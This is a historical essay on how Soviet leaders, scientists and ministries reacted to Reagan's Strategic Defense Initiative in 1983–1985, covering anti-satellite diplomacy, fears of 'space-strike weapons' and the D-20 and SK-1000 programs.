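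The 1983 draft went further than the 1981 text, which the senators found had prohibited weapons in orbit and attacks on other countries' satellites but did not cover the testing, development or deployment of anti-satellite systems. The offer to dismantle existing systems was new. American plans for an anti-satellite missile explain this addition at least as well as Reagan's speech does. The Air Force had scheduled the first flight tests of its fighter-launched missile for late 1983, and the senators suspected that Andropov wanted to turn public opinion against the tests. The speech probably made the proposals more useful to Moscow, because it had already drawn attention to weapons in space.

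American critics objected that the Soviet Union was offering a moratorium on anti-satellite weapons after it had already developed one. *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs*, a hostile but detailed article in Reason, called the moratorium a sham. The United States had retired its last anti-satellite weapon in 1975. The Soviet weapon, ready for use since at least 1971, was a three-ton spacecraft that chased its target in orbit and destroyed it with shrapnel. When the Carter administration suggested a moratorium in 1978, the Soviet Union kept testing.

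How good the Soviet weapon was became part of the argument in Congress. In June 1983 Representative George Brown, who opposed the American missile, displayed posters in the House claiming that the Soviets would need three shots to be 95 percent sure of destroying a satellite. If p is the chance that one shot succeeds and the shots are independent, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.95

and p is about 63 percent. Reason counted seven successes in ten tests of the standard version, or 70 percent, and six in the last seven. The two sides were closer on the overall figure than their language suggested. Brown called the weapon "ludicrously ineffective", while Reason considered it a real threat to American reconnaissance satellites.

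Reason was right that Moscow gave up little by declaring the moratorium in August 1983, because the weapon was operational and the latest series of tests had ended in mid-1982. But the Soviet Union kept to the moratorium after the United States tested its own missile in 1984 and 1985. The moratorium did not stop Soviet engineers from designing new weapons, but Podvig found that it was still complicating work on an improved version of the Soviet weapon in 1989 and 1990.

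The draft treaty is harder to judge, because submitting it committed Moscow to nothing unless Washington agreed. It had serious problems for the United States. It would have banned the military use of manned spacecraft, and the Pentagon planned to launch most of its satellites on the space shuttle. Inspectors would also have struggled to find small missiles carried by aircraft, or to confirm that the Soviet weapon was gone, since its rockets had other uses. The senators asked Andropov three times whether he would accept the necessary checks, and he said yes without giving details. They wanted Washington to reopen negotiations to find out whether he meant it.

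Soviet statements about the existing weapon made Andropov's offer harder to believe. According to Reason, Soviet officials denied having such a system, so by their own account they had nothing to dismantle. Mikhail Gorbachev was more candid in July 1985, when he wrote to American scientists about scrapping the systems "already possessed" by both countries.

### What officials discussed in private

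The Military Industrial Commission (VPK) held about 20 meetings between July and September 1983, the quarter in which Andropov made his proposals. Kataev kept notes on the agenda. Podvig found no topic at any of the meetings that he could link to the American initiative.

This is good evidence that the speech had not yet changed Soviet weapons programs. It is weaker evidence about the diplomacy, which was not the VPK's job, and it covers only three months. Soon after Reagan's announcement, the commission did ask a group of experts to assess beam weapons. But Podvig concludes that the political leaders, the military and the industry did not yet appreciate the scale of the American program or take it into account in their decisions.

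The Politburo was also preoccupied with other issues. On 31 May, ten weeks after the speech, Andropov opened a discussion of the American missiles due in Europe and of a tough declaration that the leaders of seven Western powers had just issued at Williamsburg, Virginia. In the minutes of the Politburo (1983), he said that an anti-Soviet coalition was forming, then discussed Japan, China and the Middle East. Neither his opening statement nor the replies by Ustinov and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko mentioned Reagan's missile defense. Ustinov's only remark about space was that the Americans seemed to be considering setting up a space command.

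Andropov complained that Soviet coverage of NATO's strategic preparations was "quite calm", and he wanted to mobilize public opinion in Europe and America against the new missiles. He also said that the Soviet media should not scare people with war. The minutes support what Lambeth and Lewis had inferred from newspapers and broadcasts alone, that in the spring of 1983 Soviet leaders were much more concerned with the missiles in Europe than with a defense that did not exist.

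### Pershing II, RYaN and the war scare

NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe, 464 of them slow cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles. NATO presented them as an answer to the SS-20, a three-warhead Soviet missile that could reach all of Western Europe. The Pershing II worried Moscow most because it was fast. Andropov told the senators that it would give the Soviet Union six minutes' warning, while Soviet missiles needed at least 20 minutes to reach the United States.

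Soviet behavior suggests that this fear was genuine. Podvig, citing accounts by Soviet missile-defense specialists, says that the Soviet Union made a great effort to ensure Moscow's defenses could detect and intercept the Pershing II. When the deployments began in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Moscow made no comparable sacrifice in response to that year's missile-defense speech.

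Podvig thinks, however, that Moscow saw the European missiles, the American strategic buildup and the proposed defense as parts of one effort to change the balance. Reagan's speech may therefore have reinforced an existing fear.

The same is true of RYaN, a Soviet intelligence operation named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Andropov launched it in 1981, when he still ran the KGB, and Soviet military intelligence took part. Officers abroad had to look for signs that NATO was preparing to strike first, such as lights on late in defense ministries or unusual activity at blood banks. KGB headquarters sent detailed instructions to its London station in February 1983, a month before Reagan's speech. In January, Andropov had also told Warsaw Pact leaders that it was hard to say how much of American nuclear policy was blackmail and how much was readiness for a fatal step.

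Relations worsened in the autumn. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The CIA's *Soviet Public Treatment of President Reagan Since November 1980* concluded that Soviet leaders, who had usually avoided direct personal attacks on Reagan, began making them after his administration accused them of knowingly shooting down the airliner. Andropov's accusation in March that Reagan was lying looks like an early exception. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

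Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer was cover for a real attack. Those who think so rely heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, and on signs that Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. In a 1990 review, the president's intelligence advisers also took the danger seriously. Skeptics say that nobody has found a record of the Politburo treating the exercise as an emergency, and that several senior Soviet officers later recalled no special alarm. They also question RYaN reports as evidence, because officers abroad sent the warning signs headquarters had asked for, whether or not they believed them.

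The Politburo's May discussion gives the skeptics some support. Gromyko told his colleagues that he did not think the Americans would dare use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and nobody proposed emergency measures in reply. But he said this five months before Able Archer, and before the Soviets shot down the airliner and the first Pershing II reached Germany.

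## Soviet scientists' assessments and the fear of attack from space

Soviet experts doubted from early on that the United States could soon build the beam weapons associated with SDI. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission (VPK) set up a commission to evaluate the technology. Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist who later advised Gorbachev on SDI, chaired the group, which included scientists and representatives of the military and the defense industry. According to Podvig, its main conclusion was that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of directed-energy weapons before about 2000.

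Podvig bases this on a 2002 interview with Nikolai Detinov, a former Soviet arms-control official, and a government memo of December 1986, not on the commission's own report. The commission's conclusion is therefore better established than its reasoning.

The commission's finding was also less reassuring than it sounds. Reagan had said that the work might take until the end of the century or longer, so the commission roughly agreed with him about the date. The Soviet Union expected to keep some of its 1980s missiles in service through the 1990s, so its planners had to consider what defenses those missiles would face. The finding also covered only beam weapons, while the first defense that SDI's managers proposed to deploy would have used interceptors.

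The finding also did not rule out a partial defense, which could still blunt a weakened Soviet retaliation. Gorbachev accepted the scientists' doubts about a perfect shield, telling Time in September 1985 that it was "sheer fantasy" to think SDI could make the United States invulnerable. But as Lambeth and Lewis point out, he added that even a system with limited capabilities would be "very dangerous".

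Velikhov was also involved in a better-known study of SDI by the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. While the VPK's commission advised the officials who ran weapons development, the committee's study group worked closely with American scientists and published its findings. Drafts circulated in Moscow in 1983, a Russian edition appeared in 1984, and an English-language book followed in late 1986. Lambeth and Lewis thought the book was unusually handsome by Soviet standards and clearly meant for Western defense specialists and the American media.

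Podvig considers it almost certain that the secret and public studies reached very similar conclusions. This is plausible for their conclusions about the technology, since Velikhov helped direct both. But the committee behind the public studies also wanted to persuade foreigners to oppose SDI, so its reports are weak evidence of how the VPK's experts judged the military danger.

The armed forces, like the physicists, examined SDI. Defense Minister Ustinov held a series of meetings with the president of the Academy of Sciences, probably in 1983, and the Air Defense Forces had an SDI study group that gave a briefing in December 1985. Despite this work, the defense industry still asked for a program to match the American one.

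### What the Soviets had learned from their own lasers

The Soviet Union had already tried to develop high-power lasers for missile defense in a large 1970s program called Terra-3. The government ended the program in 1978, after the lasers had failed to show the performance needed to intercept a warhead. Soviet designers proposed other beam weapons against missiles and satellites during the decade, and Podvig found that the authorities rejected them all.

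American officials described Soviet laser research as much more formidable. Lambeth and Lewis repeat government claims that it employed more than 10,000 scientists and engineers at six sites, and that a laser at the Sary Shagan test range could already interfere with satellites in low orbit. These claims could be true even though Terra-3 failed, because blinding a satellite's sensors takes far less energy than destroying a warhead, which has a heat shield to survive reentry.

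Soviet officials could attribute the failure of Terra-3's lasers to the difficulty of the physics, in which case the Americans would probably fail too, or to weaknesses in Soviet engineering, in which case the Americans might succeed. According to *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008), experience with military lasers, high-power microwaves and the X-ray laser persuaded some Soviet scientists that the threat from SDI was exaggerated. A general who knew only that Soviet computers lagged behind American ones had less reason to discount the threat.

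### Weapons that could strike the ground

Westwick thinks historians have overlooked an important reason for the alarm. Soviet officials feared that the Americans could use SDI's weapons to attack the Soviet Union directly. They avoided the program's official name and spoke of "space-strike weapons", a term the Soviet military coined to cover weapons in space that could hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight.

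Andropov warned in 1983 of a shield that would protect the United States from retaliation after it launched a nuclear missile attack. In Westwick's account, the shield itself could carry out the attack. This would explain why the alarm persisted despite the experts' skepticism. Decoys and faster-burning rockets might get Soviet missiles past an American defense, but they would not protect a command center in Moscow from a laser overhead.

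The technical basis for the fear was that a laser powerful enough to destroy missiles might also be able to attack targets on the ground. Westwick gives the example of an orbiting 25-megawatt laser that delivers a kilojoule to each square centimeter of a missile. If it could deliver similar energy to the ground, that would be far more than enough to ignite combustible material or kill people.

American weapons designers were also discussing nuclear bombs that would channel their energy in one direction. In one scenario, a one-kiloton bomb in high orbit would send out a burst of microwaves that could destroy electronics over an area larger than Moscow. Such an attack would complicate deterrence, because Soviet leaders might find it hard to justify destroying New York in response to the loss of electronics in Moscow.

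Soviet officers also worried about the speed of an attack from space. In April 1986 General G. G. Batenin said that one could come "in nanoseconds" and leave the General Staff no time to decide anything. He was exaggerating, since even light takes about ten milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometers. But such an attack would still have given far less warning than the six minutes Andropov expected from a Pershing II.

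Westwick finds that people in particular parts of the Soviet system believed SDI could be used to attack from space. One was General Nikolai Chervov, whose department in the General Staff helped finalize arms-control documents. A Soviet laser scientist remembered other "hotheads" who took the idea seriously at TsNIIMash, the main analysis institute of the Ministry of General Machine Building. The ministry's Energia design bureau had drawn up plans for armed space stations, including one to strike targets on the ground. According to Podvig, a 1976 government decision had ordered research on weapons for combat "in space and from space". Officials who had considered such weapons for their own country could easily imagine that the Americans were considering them too.

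The Committee of Soviet Scientists, which was publicly skeptical of the shield, also warned that space weapons could attack targets on the ground. In a 1983 draft, its study group wrote that a space-based system could be "a direct weapon of attack", suited to a first strike. In a chapter on the subject in the 1984 report, the group judged beam weapons especially effective for blinding command centers and disrupting communications. Westwick presents these warnings as evidence of real fear, but they are weaker evidence than a secret document would be, because the committee wrote for the public and the draft he cites is in the papers of Hans Bethe, an American physicist.

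Better evidence comes from inside the government. Savranskaya cites a Politburo record from May 1987 that uses the term "space-strike weapons" for SDI, so officials used it among themselves as well as in speeches. She also writes that many Soviet leaders who had lived through the war saw in SDI the possibility of a "blitzkrieg from space", which reminded them of Germany's surprise attack in June 1941. Some officials who used the term may not have expected an attack, because officials often adopt their own diplomats' vocabulary.

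Soviet military magazines offer contrary evidence. Lambeth and Lewis examined six long articles on American space weapons that the Soviet Air Force's monthly published in 1984 and 1985. The articles never used the term "space-strike weapons" and dwelt on the technical difficulties facing SDI. One writer called lasers and other beam weapons in space a matter for "the very distant future". The monthly of the air-defense forces ran one article on SDI in those two years, compared with about a dozen on American cruise missiles and tactical aircraft.

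If officers across the Soviet forces had feared a sudden laser attack, their professional magazines would probably have warned them about it. The fear was probably strongest among people who worked on space weapons or negotiated about them. It may also have drawn on an older suspicion of the American space program. In an earlier version of his study, Podvig (2013) argued that SDI's dependence on weapons in space confirmed what the Soviet leadership already believed about the program's military potential.

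### Could lasers burn cities?

Some Americans had noticed the offensive potential of space weapons before the Soviets complained about it. In July 1982 Edward Teller, the physicist who promoted the X-ray laser, wrote to Reagan that beam weapons above enemy territory could devastate civilian and military equipment over very large areas. The CIA noted in September 1983 that weapons in space could attack targets on the ground.

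In May 1985 Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, two analysts at the think tank R&D Associates, tried to calculate the effect of laser attacks on cities. Their company had grown out of the RAND Corporation, and Latter had written a book with Teller. They estimated how much heat a given number of orbiting lasers could deliver to the ground, allowing for the spread of the beam and turbulence in the air, and compared it with the heat needed to start fires. Their list of things that could catch fire included the clothes people were wearing. They concluded that the cities would "almost certainly" burn to the ground, and that an attack would take minutes for each city and minutes to hours for a whole country.

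They were writing about Soviet lasers attacking American cities. If both countries built laser defenses, each could use them to burn the other's cities, so SDI might replace nuclear deterrence with deterrence by lasers.

A rough calculation shows why "minutes per city" is not absurd. Suppose an attacker wants to start one fire in every square of 100 by 100 meters across 1,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Moscow. That makes 100,000 fires. If each fire requires heating one square meter with 40 joules per square centimeter, the total energy is

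100,000 × 10,000 cm² × 40 J/cm² = 40 billion joules.

A 20-megawatt laser emits that much in 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Ten lasers would need a little over three minutes.

The Los Angeles Times opinion article *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword* estimates that a defense needs 10 or 20 times as many lasers in orbit as can take part in any one battle. A defender could use only the lasers overhead at the time, but a country that wanted to burn cities could use them all in turn as they passed over.

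This calculation leaves out almost everything that would go wrong. Clouds would block the beams, and many of the small fires would burn out or be put out by firefighters. The hydrogen-fluoride laser that SDI was developing would work especially badly because water vapor in the air absorbs its infrared light.

In the Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), Samuel Cohen, known as the father of the neutron bomb, raised several of these objections. He noted that Latter and Martinelli's paper was only seven pages long, carried a warning that almost every statement in it needed further study, and did not compare the cost of lasers with that of other weapons. He added that the Soviets could shield important targets or put them underground. Above all, he argued, the United States already had nuclear missiles that could burn cities far more effectively, and it did not plan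 to attack cities in order to kill people.

Robert English, a critic of SDI, had responded to the argument about clouds by saying that an attacker, unlike a defender, could wait for good weather. Cohen called it ridiculous to wait for good weather once a war had begun. He was right about a war already under way, but the Soviets feared a surprise attack, and an attacker planning one could choose a clear day.

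### The argument over capability and intent

Gorbachev described the Soviet fear to Reagan in a letter of 10 June 1985. He wrote that the United States talked about defense but was really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon" for use in space. He asked what difference it made whether a disarming first strike came from missiles or lasers, and answered that lasers could carry it out almost instantly. He added that neither country could rely on assurances of good intentions where its national security was at stake, and that a government had to judge a weapon by its capabilities, "not by public statements regarding its mission".

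George Shultz passed on the translation in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, commenting that at first glance it contained nothing "particularly new".

Expert skepticism did not reassure Gorbachev. He wrote that starting work on the program was destabilizing, "regardless even of its final results". He argued that uncertainty alone would prevent limits on nuclear weapons and encourage both countries to build more, much as McNamara had argued in 1967. But Gorbachev did not apply the same standard to his own programs. He told Reagan that the Soviet Union was not developing attack weapons for space, although its engineers had been working on an anti-satellite laser for use in orbit since 1976.

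Reagan replied to Gorbachev in November 1985, after they had met in Geneva. He conceded that Gorbachev could not take such matters on faith, but assured him that the United States had "no intention" of using SDI to gain any advantage. Reagan could have said this whatever his intentions were, and Gorbachev had explained five months earlier why he would not accept such an assurance.

By then, American officials had begun to take the Soviet complaint more seriously. Gorbachev's persistence at Geneva had impressed Shultz and his arms-control adviser Paul Nitze, who told Shultz that the concern was "not entirely misplaced". The State Department sought technical advice from the National Academy of Sciences' committee on international security and arms control. In March 1986 three physicists from the committee, Richard Muller, Charles Townes and Richard Garwin, briefed the department. They judged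 lasers inefficient for starting fires and useless against missile silos, and considered aircraft on the ground and submarines in port more realistic targets. They said the most potent use might be to blind people over large areas, which troubled two of the briefing paper's referees.

The physicists concluded that space-strike weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Shultz had suggested negotiating limits on weapons that could strike the ground while keeping SDI. The physicists saw no need for such limits, because American negotiators could credibly say that SDI was neither developing such weapons nor intended for that use. But they warned that this answer raised a problem of "intent vs. capability".

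Reagan used a similar argument at Reykjavik in October 1986. He told Gorbachev that SDI's purpose was not to attack targets on the ground, and that no weapons were "more reliable, more effective and faster than ballistic missiles". This argument was better than his earlier assurance because Gorbachev could check the reasoning without trusting him. If missiles did the job better, the United States had little reason to spend billions on lasers to do it. But Reagan was wrong about speed, which was what worried the Soviet General Staff. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the continents. An attacker that only wanted to disable radars and command posts before launching its missiles might prefer a weaker weapon that gave no warning.

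The Soviets would have found verifiable limits harder to dismiss than promises. Westwick suggests that Washington could have clarified whether the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in space covered beam weapons. Before SDI, the Soviets had suggested that particle beams might count as weapons of mass destruction, and the American government had replied that most would not, because they were "by nature point weapons". An agreed rule might not have satisfied the General Staff, but it would have tested how much the Soviet objection depended on fear of attacks against the ground.

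### Other explanations for the alarm

Fear of attack from space is one of several possible explanations for the Soviet reaction to SDI. Westwick lists four others that Western analysts proposed in addition to propaganda. One of them, the danger of a partial defense combined with a first strike, fits both Andropov's reply and Gorbachev's remarks to Time. The others need closer examination, because much of the evidence for them would also fit a different explanation.

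**Faith in American ingenuity.** The United States had repeatedly produced new weapons, from the atomic bomb to the cruise missile, and Soviet officials may have expected it to do so again. Savranskaya believes that Gorbachev feared SDI partly because he knew how weak Soviet computing was and expected to lose an arms race in space. Velikhov doubted the beam weapons, but in November 1986 he spoke of "serious apprehensions" about American progress in computers, accuracy and miniaturization. He thought this progress might eventually allow the United States to destroy Soviet strategic weapons without using nuclear ones.

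Velikhov's remark is the best evidence that the Soviets feared American technology in general, because a fear of lasers alone should not extend to SDI's by-products. Internal estimates would provide a stricter test, since Soviet experts who believed in American ingenuity should have moved their forecasts for beam weapons earlier after American successes. The commission's forecast of about 2000 does not suggest that its members had much faith in that ingenuity.

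Public statements are less useful as evidence of whether the Soviets were afraid. Gorbachev denied in his June letter that he was afraid of "falling behind technologically", and the Nobel laureate Nikolai Basov said in 1985 that Soviet scientists would have no trouble building lasers to intercept missiles. Lambeth and Lewis suspect that boasts like Basov's concealed anxiety. They may be right, but if confidence is treated as a sign of fear just as worry is, no Soviet statement could be evidence of a lack of fear.

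Lambeth and Lewis list the threat to Soviet prestige and parity first among the Soviet Union's immediate concerns. The Soviet claim to equality with the United States rested on nuclear missiles, which Moscow had spent two decades building and Reagan proposed to make obsolete. His program could damage Soviet standing even if it never worked, because it could make Soviet missiles look obsolete. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Sees ‘Star Wars’ Causing Tensions to Soar* reports that in November 1985 Gorbachev accused the United States of an "imperial tilt" toward military and technological superiority over other countries.

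Parity also had a military purpose, so a leader worried about his ability to retaliate would complain about American superiority in much the same words as one worried about status. To separate the two motives, we would look for private discussions of what allies and neutral countries would think of Soviet power, or for a willingness to spend money on matching SDI even after the General Staff had found a cheaper way to defeat it. Lambeth and Lewis's explanation is reasonable but largely untested. They wrote in 1988 without access to Soviet archives, so they had to infer the motive from published statements and Soviet history.

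Soviet leaders felt betrayed over the ABM Treaty. They had favored missile defenses in the 1960s, but then accepted the American argument that defenses were destabilizing and signed the treaty. Eleven years later, an American president rejected that argument. In his June letter, Gorbachev called the treaty "the only correct conclusion" and claimed that the mere announcement of SDI contradicted it.

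Soviet complaints about SDI focused heavily on space, which suggests that betrayal of the ABM Treaty was not the main grievance. If it had been, Soviet officials should have objected as strongly to a prohibited system on the ground, and a firm American commitment to the treaty should have calmed them. The Soviet Union was also building a large radar away from its borders, which Lambeth and Lewis describe as a violation of the treaty. This makes it harder to believe that Soviet leaders felt betrayed, but they could still have valued the treaty for other reasons. Podvig finds that they believed they could not safely reduce their missiles unless both countries limited defenses, and that this belief did not depend on any particular concern about SDI.

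A cautious planner may prepare for a threat he considers unlikely. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the Americans will build an effective defense, and that being unprepared for it would cost the Soviet Union 100 billion rubles. It makes sense to spend up to 5 billion on a precaution that would prevent the loss. After reading a skeptical report, he might lower his estimate to 2 percent, but he would still want to spend up to 2 billion.

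General Sergei Lebedev of the General Staff came close to this reasoning when responding to American claims of remarkable progress in SDI. He said the Soviets had to believe the claims "to be on the safe side". SDI might not have looked feasible at the time, but they feared it would reach a stage "where it cannot be stopped".

This explanation fits the combination of technical doubt and continued concern better than the others. It also helps answer an objection from Cohen, who argued that the United States could not be planning a first strike because it had only 1,040 land-based warheads accurate and powerful enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. By his count, it needed about 4,200, or three for each of 1,398 Soviet missiles. A planner looking ahead to 2000 would also have counted future weapons, including more MX missiles and the new submarine-launched Trident D5.

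But worst-case planning should have applied from the night of the speech, when the Soviets knew least about the program. The VPK did not discuss the program at any of its meetings that summer, and Soviet planners seem to have started hedging only after the United States had committed money and set up an office for it. Worst-case planning also justifies modest precautions, not an expensive copy of a program that Soviet experts expected to fail.

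Soviet officials may have pretended to be afraid as propaganda, to turn Western opinion against SDI. If so, we should find that they expressed alarm in public but were calm in private. The military magazines partly fit this pattern, and so does the committee's well-produced book. Gorbachev's letter does not settle whether the fear was real, because he was trying to persuade Reagan.

In March 1986, Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" and said that they should "overcome our obsession with it". His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recorded this in a memoir, which is weaker evidence than minutes, but Gorbachev would have had no reason to talk his advisers out of a fear they were only pretending to feel. Westwick adds that the propaganda campaign was poor diplomacy, since the more the Soviets objected to SDI, the more the Americans could hope to get for it in negotiations.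 Propaganda therefore explains some of the volume and timing of the complaints, but not the worry behind them.

### Who overbought it?

The VPK's commission and the writers in the Air Force's magazine did not overestimate SDI. The space scientist Roald Sagdeyev's joke in his memoirs, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it," makes it sound as if the whole country did.

The description fits Chervov and the analysts at TsNIIMash better, since they accepted the most frightening version of what SDI could do. By his own account, it also fits Gorbachev for a time. He had Velikhov and Sagdeyev to tell him the technology was far off, but he also had to keep the support of the military and the defense industry. Westwick thinks he was still trying to appease them in early 1986. The design bureaus could use SDI to argue for their own projects whether or not they believed it would work.

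Sagdeyev himself had a part in the selling, since he and the defense analyst Andrei Kokoshin had led the study group whose 1984 report contained the chapter on attacking ground targets from space. The physicists doubted that the weapons would work any time soon, but Detinov told Podvig that their internal reports still recommended more research on directed energy.

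## The July 1985 decision to match the American program

On 15 July 1985 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved the nearest Soviet equivalent to SDI, a large package of research and development on missile defense and military space systems. The defense industry had assembled the package and brought it to the leadership. Podvig calls this arguably the high point of the Soviet response, but notes that the decision did not commit the country to deploying anything. The stated aim was to have "a technical and technological base" ready by 1995, in case the Soviet Union needed a layered defense on the ground and in space.

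A layered defense has several chances to hit each warhead. If each of three layers independently stops half of the warheads that reach it, 500 out of 1,000 get past the first layer, 250 past the second and 125 past the third. More get through when the same trick, such as a good decoy, works against more than one layer.

The Soviet decision was a symmetric response, meaning one that builds the same kind of system as the rival. Like SDI, it postponed the expensive choice. The Americans were due to make that choice in the early 1990s, and the Soviet leadership gave itself until 1995.

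Podvig takes the stated aim from a memo in the Kataev papers. Officials wrote the memo to prepare for American charges that the Soviet Union was breaking arms-control agreements. They had a reason to stress research, because the ABM Treaty did not mention it. But they were describing the "actual situation" to colleagues, whom they had little to gain by misleading. The schedules were less tentative than the aim, however. One of the new defenses was supposed to be ready for deployment by 1992.

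### D-20, the defenses on the ground

The package had two parts, each under a different ministry. The Ministry of Radio Industry ran D-20, which covered ground-based defenses. D-20's main project was A-135, a new version of the missile defense around Moscow that the ABM Treaty allowed. The government had approved A-135 in 1978, five years before Reagan's speech.

According to the Kataev papers, A-135 was supposed to intercept up to 35 of NATO's 108 planned Pershing II missiles, and its successor, A-235, up to 80. These figures show that by the mid-1980s the designers had the Pershing II in mind, which wasn't part of SDI. The Pershing II wasn't the reason the Soviet Union began these systems, though, since the government approved them before NATO decided to deploy the missile.

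The industry had until 1988 to finish a draft design of A-235 and a preliminary design of another system, A-1035. One of the two was meant to protect "main administrative centers and military objects". To deploy such a system, the Soviet Union would have had to change or leave the ABM Treaty, and Soviet diplomats objected to SDI on the same grounds.

D-20 also included short-range defenses for military sites. S-550 was a mobile, or at least movable, system for "objects of special importance". It continued S-225, a project from the early 1960s that the authorities had ended in the early 1980s. If S-550 was truly mobile, the treaty prohibited even testing it.

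Sambo was a last-moment defense for missile silos. It appears to have relied on metal rods to destroy warheads just above the silo, much like Swarmjet, an American idea of the time. A warhead aimed at a silo has to come to it, so the defender doesn't need to find and hit it far away. But the warhead may explode nearby, so the silo must be strong enough to survive a nuclear blast. About a year later, Mozyr replaced Sambo. It would have used short-range interceptors with conventional explosives.

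Defending silos affects deterrence differently from defending a city such as Moscow, because it increases the number of Soviet missiles that survive an American first strike rather than reducing the damage from American retaliation. A Soviet planner worried about accurate American missiles combined with SDI had good reason to want Sambo, even if he thought orbiting lasers were decades away.

A-135 was the most successful of these projects. Its developers began flight tests of the interceptors at their prototype site in March 1987, and builders finished the main radar that October. The armed forces then insisted that the system needed more work. They accepted it for "experimental service" in December 1989 and did not finish installing interceptors around Moscow until 1992.

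As part of D-20, the military had written technically unrealistic specifications for missile defenses, and estimates in 1987 gave A-135 and its successors a much smaller role than the optimistic estimates of 1985 had. The coming agreement to eliminate the Pershing II and other intermediate-range missiles also removed a key part of the defenses' mission.

### SK-1000, the weapons in space

The Ministry of General Machine Building ran the second part, SK-1000, which was closer to what Reagan had described. It included research on using lasers and other beam weapons to hit missiles during boost and warheads in space, and studies of "space-strike weapons". Most of these projects were supposed to produce only preliminary reports by 1987–89.

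The most advanced projects in SK-1000 were anti-satellite weapons, whose targets included the satellites of a future American missile defense. Two of them, the Skif laser and the Kaskad interceptor, dated from 1976 and would operate from orbit. Two others, Kamin and Naryad-V, were new. Kamin would place mines in orbit near American satellites. Naryad-V would launch interceptors on the SS-19, a type of missile the Soviet Union already kept in silos, and could reach satellites at altitudes from a few hundred to about 35,000 kilometers. Officials at one point discussed deploying as many as 100 of these interceptors.

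SK-1000 also included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite program, among them the Energiya heavy rocket, the Buran shuttle, the Mir space station, and reconnaissance, communications and navigation satellites. Soviet estimates put the cost of a later anti-satellite program at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's, which implies that SK-1000 was more than five times as expensive as D-20. Much of the difference probably came from projects that had little to do with stopping missiles.

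The table gives the main projects, with dates from Podvig.

| Project | Purpose | Begun | Before 1983? | Schedule set in 1985 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defense of Moscow | Approved 1978 | Yes | Ready for tests in 1987 | In experimental service from 1989 |
| A-235 | Successor to A-135 | 1975, approved 1978 | Yes | Draft design by 1988 | Slowed from 1987 |
| A-1035 | Further successor | Unclear | Possibly | Preliminary design by 1988 | Slowed from 1987 |
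| S-550 | Movable defense of key sites | Grew out of a 1960s project | In substance | Flight tests in 1990 | No recorded flight test |
| Sambo | Defense of missile silos | Unclear | Unclear | Prototype in 1987, tests in 1989 | Gave way to Mozyr, which never entered service |
| Skif | Anti-satellite laser in orbit | 1976 | Yes | First flight, of a mockup, in 1986 | Work stopped by September 1987 |
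| Kaskad | Anti-satellite interceptors in orbit | 1976 | Yes | None given | Still on the books in 1990, then probably ended |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptors on SS-19 missiles | 1985 | No | Flight tests in 1987 | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| Kamin | Space mines | 1985 | No | Flight tests in 1992 | Still on the books in 1990, then probably ended |

Only Naryad-V and Kamin were clearly new, though Naryad-V used an existing missile and a concept similar to that of the anti-satellite weapon the Soviet Union had deployed in the early 1970s. Podvig found no evidence that SK-1000's research on beam weapons continued after 1987.

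### How the ministries got their program

The defense industry was much more enthusiastic about Reagan's initiative than the political leaders or the generals. Podvig bases this claim partly on 2002 interviews with two chief designers. Memories recorded seventeen years later are usually weak evidence, but the designers had little reason to invent a story in which their own industry used an American program to get money. Westwick also writes that the Ministry of General Machine Building pushed for a large space program to match SDI, against the advice of skeptical scientists.

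The contents of the package are better evidence than the interviews. It included a navigation satellite and the Mir research station, neither of which was a missile defense. Podvig thinks the ministry bundled such projects with the answer to SDI to get more reliable access to resources. This would have protected old projects as well as helping to start new ones, since cutting Buran, for example, would now mean cutting part of the answer to SDI.

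Rivalry between ministries may also explain why the Soviet Union began Naryad-V when it already had a ground-launched anti-satellite weapon. A design bureau of the Ministry of Radio Industry had led work on the older weapon, while the Ministry of General Machine Building controlled Naryad-V completely. Naryad-V could also reach much higher orbits, so rivalry need not have been the only motive. But the leadership could have ordered a better version of the old weapon from the bureau that had built it, and that bureau's ministry was working on one at the same time.

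Some leaders distrusted missile defenses, and the leadership worried about what military spending was doing to the economy. The leadership still approved the package because, in Podvig's account, the skeptics could not offer a workable alternative.

According to the CIA's 1987 report on Soviet responses to SDI, early studies in the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and probably the Defense Ministry concluded that countering SDI would be quicker, easier and less risky than copying it. But the studies also listed fields in which Soviet research was inadequate and recommended more work on them. Ministers who wanted a larger laser program and skeptics who opposed one could therefore both have cited these studies.

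The skeptics also had no detailed plan for countermeasures, and the government did not approve one until 1987. Diplomacy offered little either, because the arms talks that opened in Geneva in March 1985 had not yet produced any limits. Skeptics in July 1985 could therefore argue that SDI would probably fail, but they had no program to offer in case it succeeded. The ministries had a program, and it required no decision on deployment for ten years.

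Mikhail Gorbachev had been general secretary for only four months. As Westwick explains, he did not clear out the Defense Ministry until 1987 or reshape the Politburo until September 1988. If he had refused the industry in 1985, he would have had to fight people whose support he still needed, over a research program that most of them could present as a precaution.

### Doubts about SALT II

The Soviet leadership was also worried about SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited each country's long-range missiles and bombers. The U.S. Senate had never approved it, but the United States had been keeping to its limits, and in 1985 American officials were openly debating whether to stop. Reagan decided in June to stay within the limits for the time being, but Podvig believes the debate strengthened the already dominant impression in Moscow that the whole structure of arms-control treaties was falling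 apart. He considers this one reason the leaders approved such a confrontational package.

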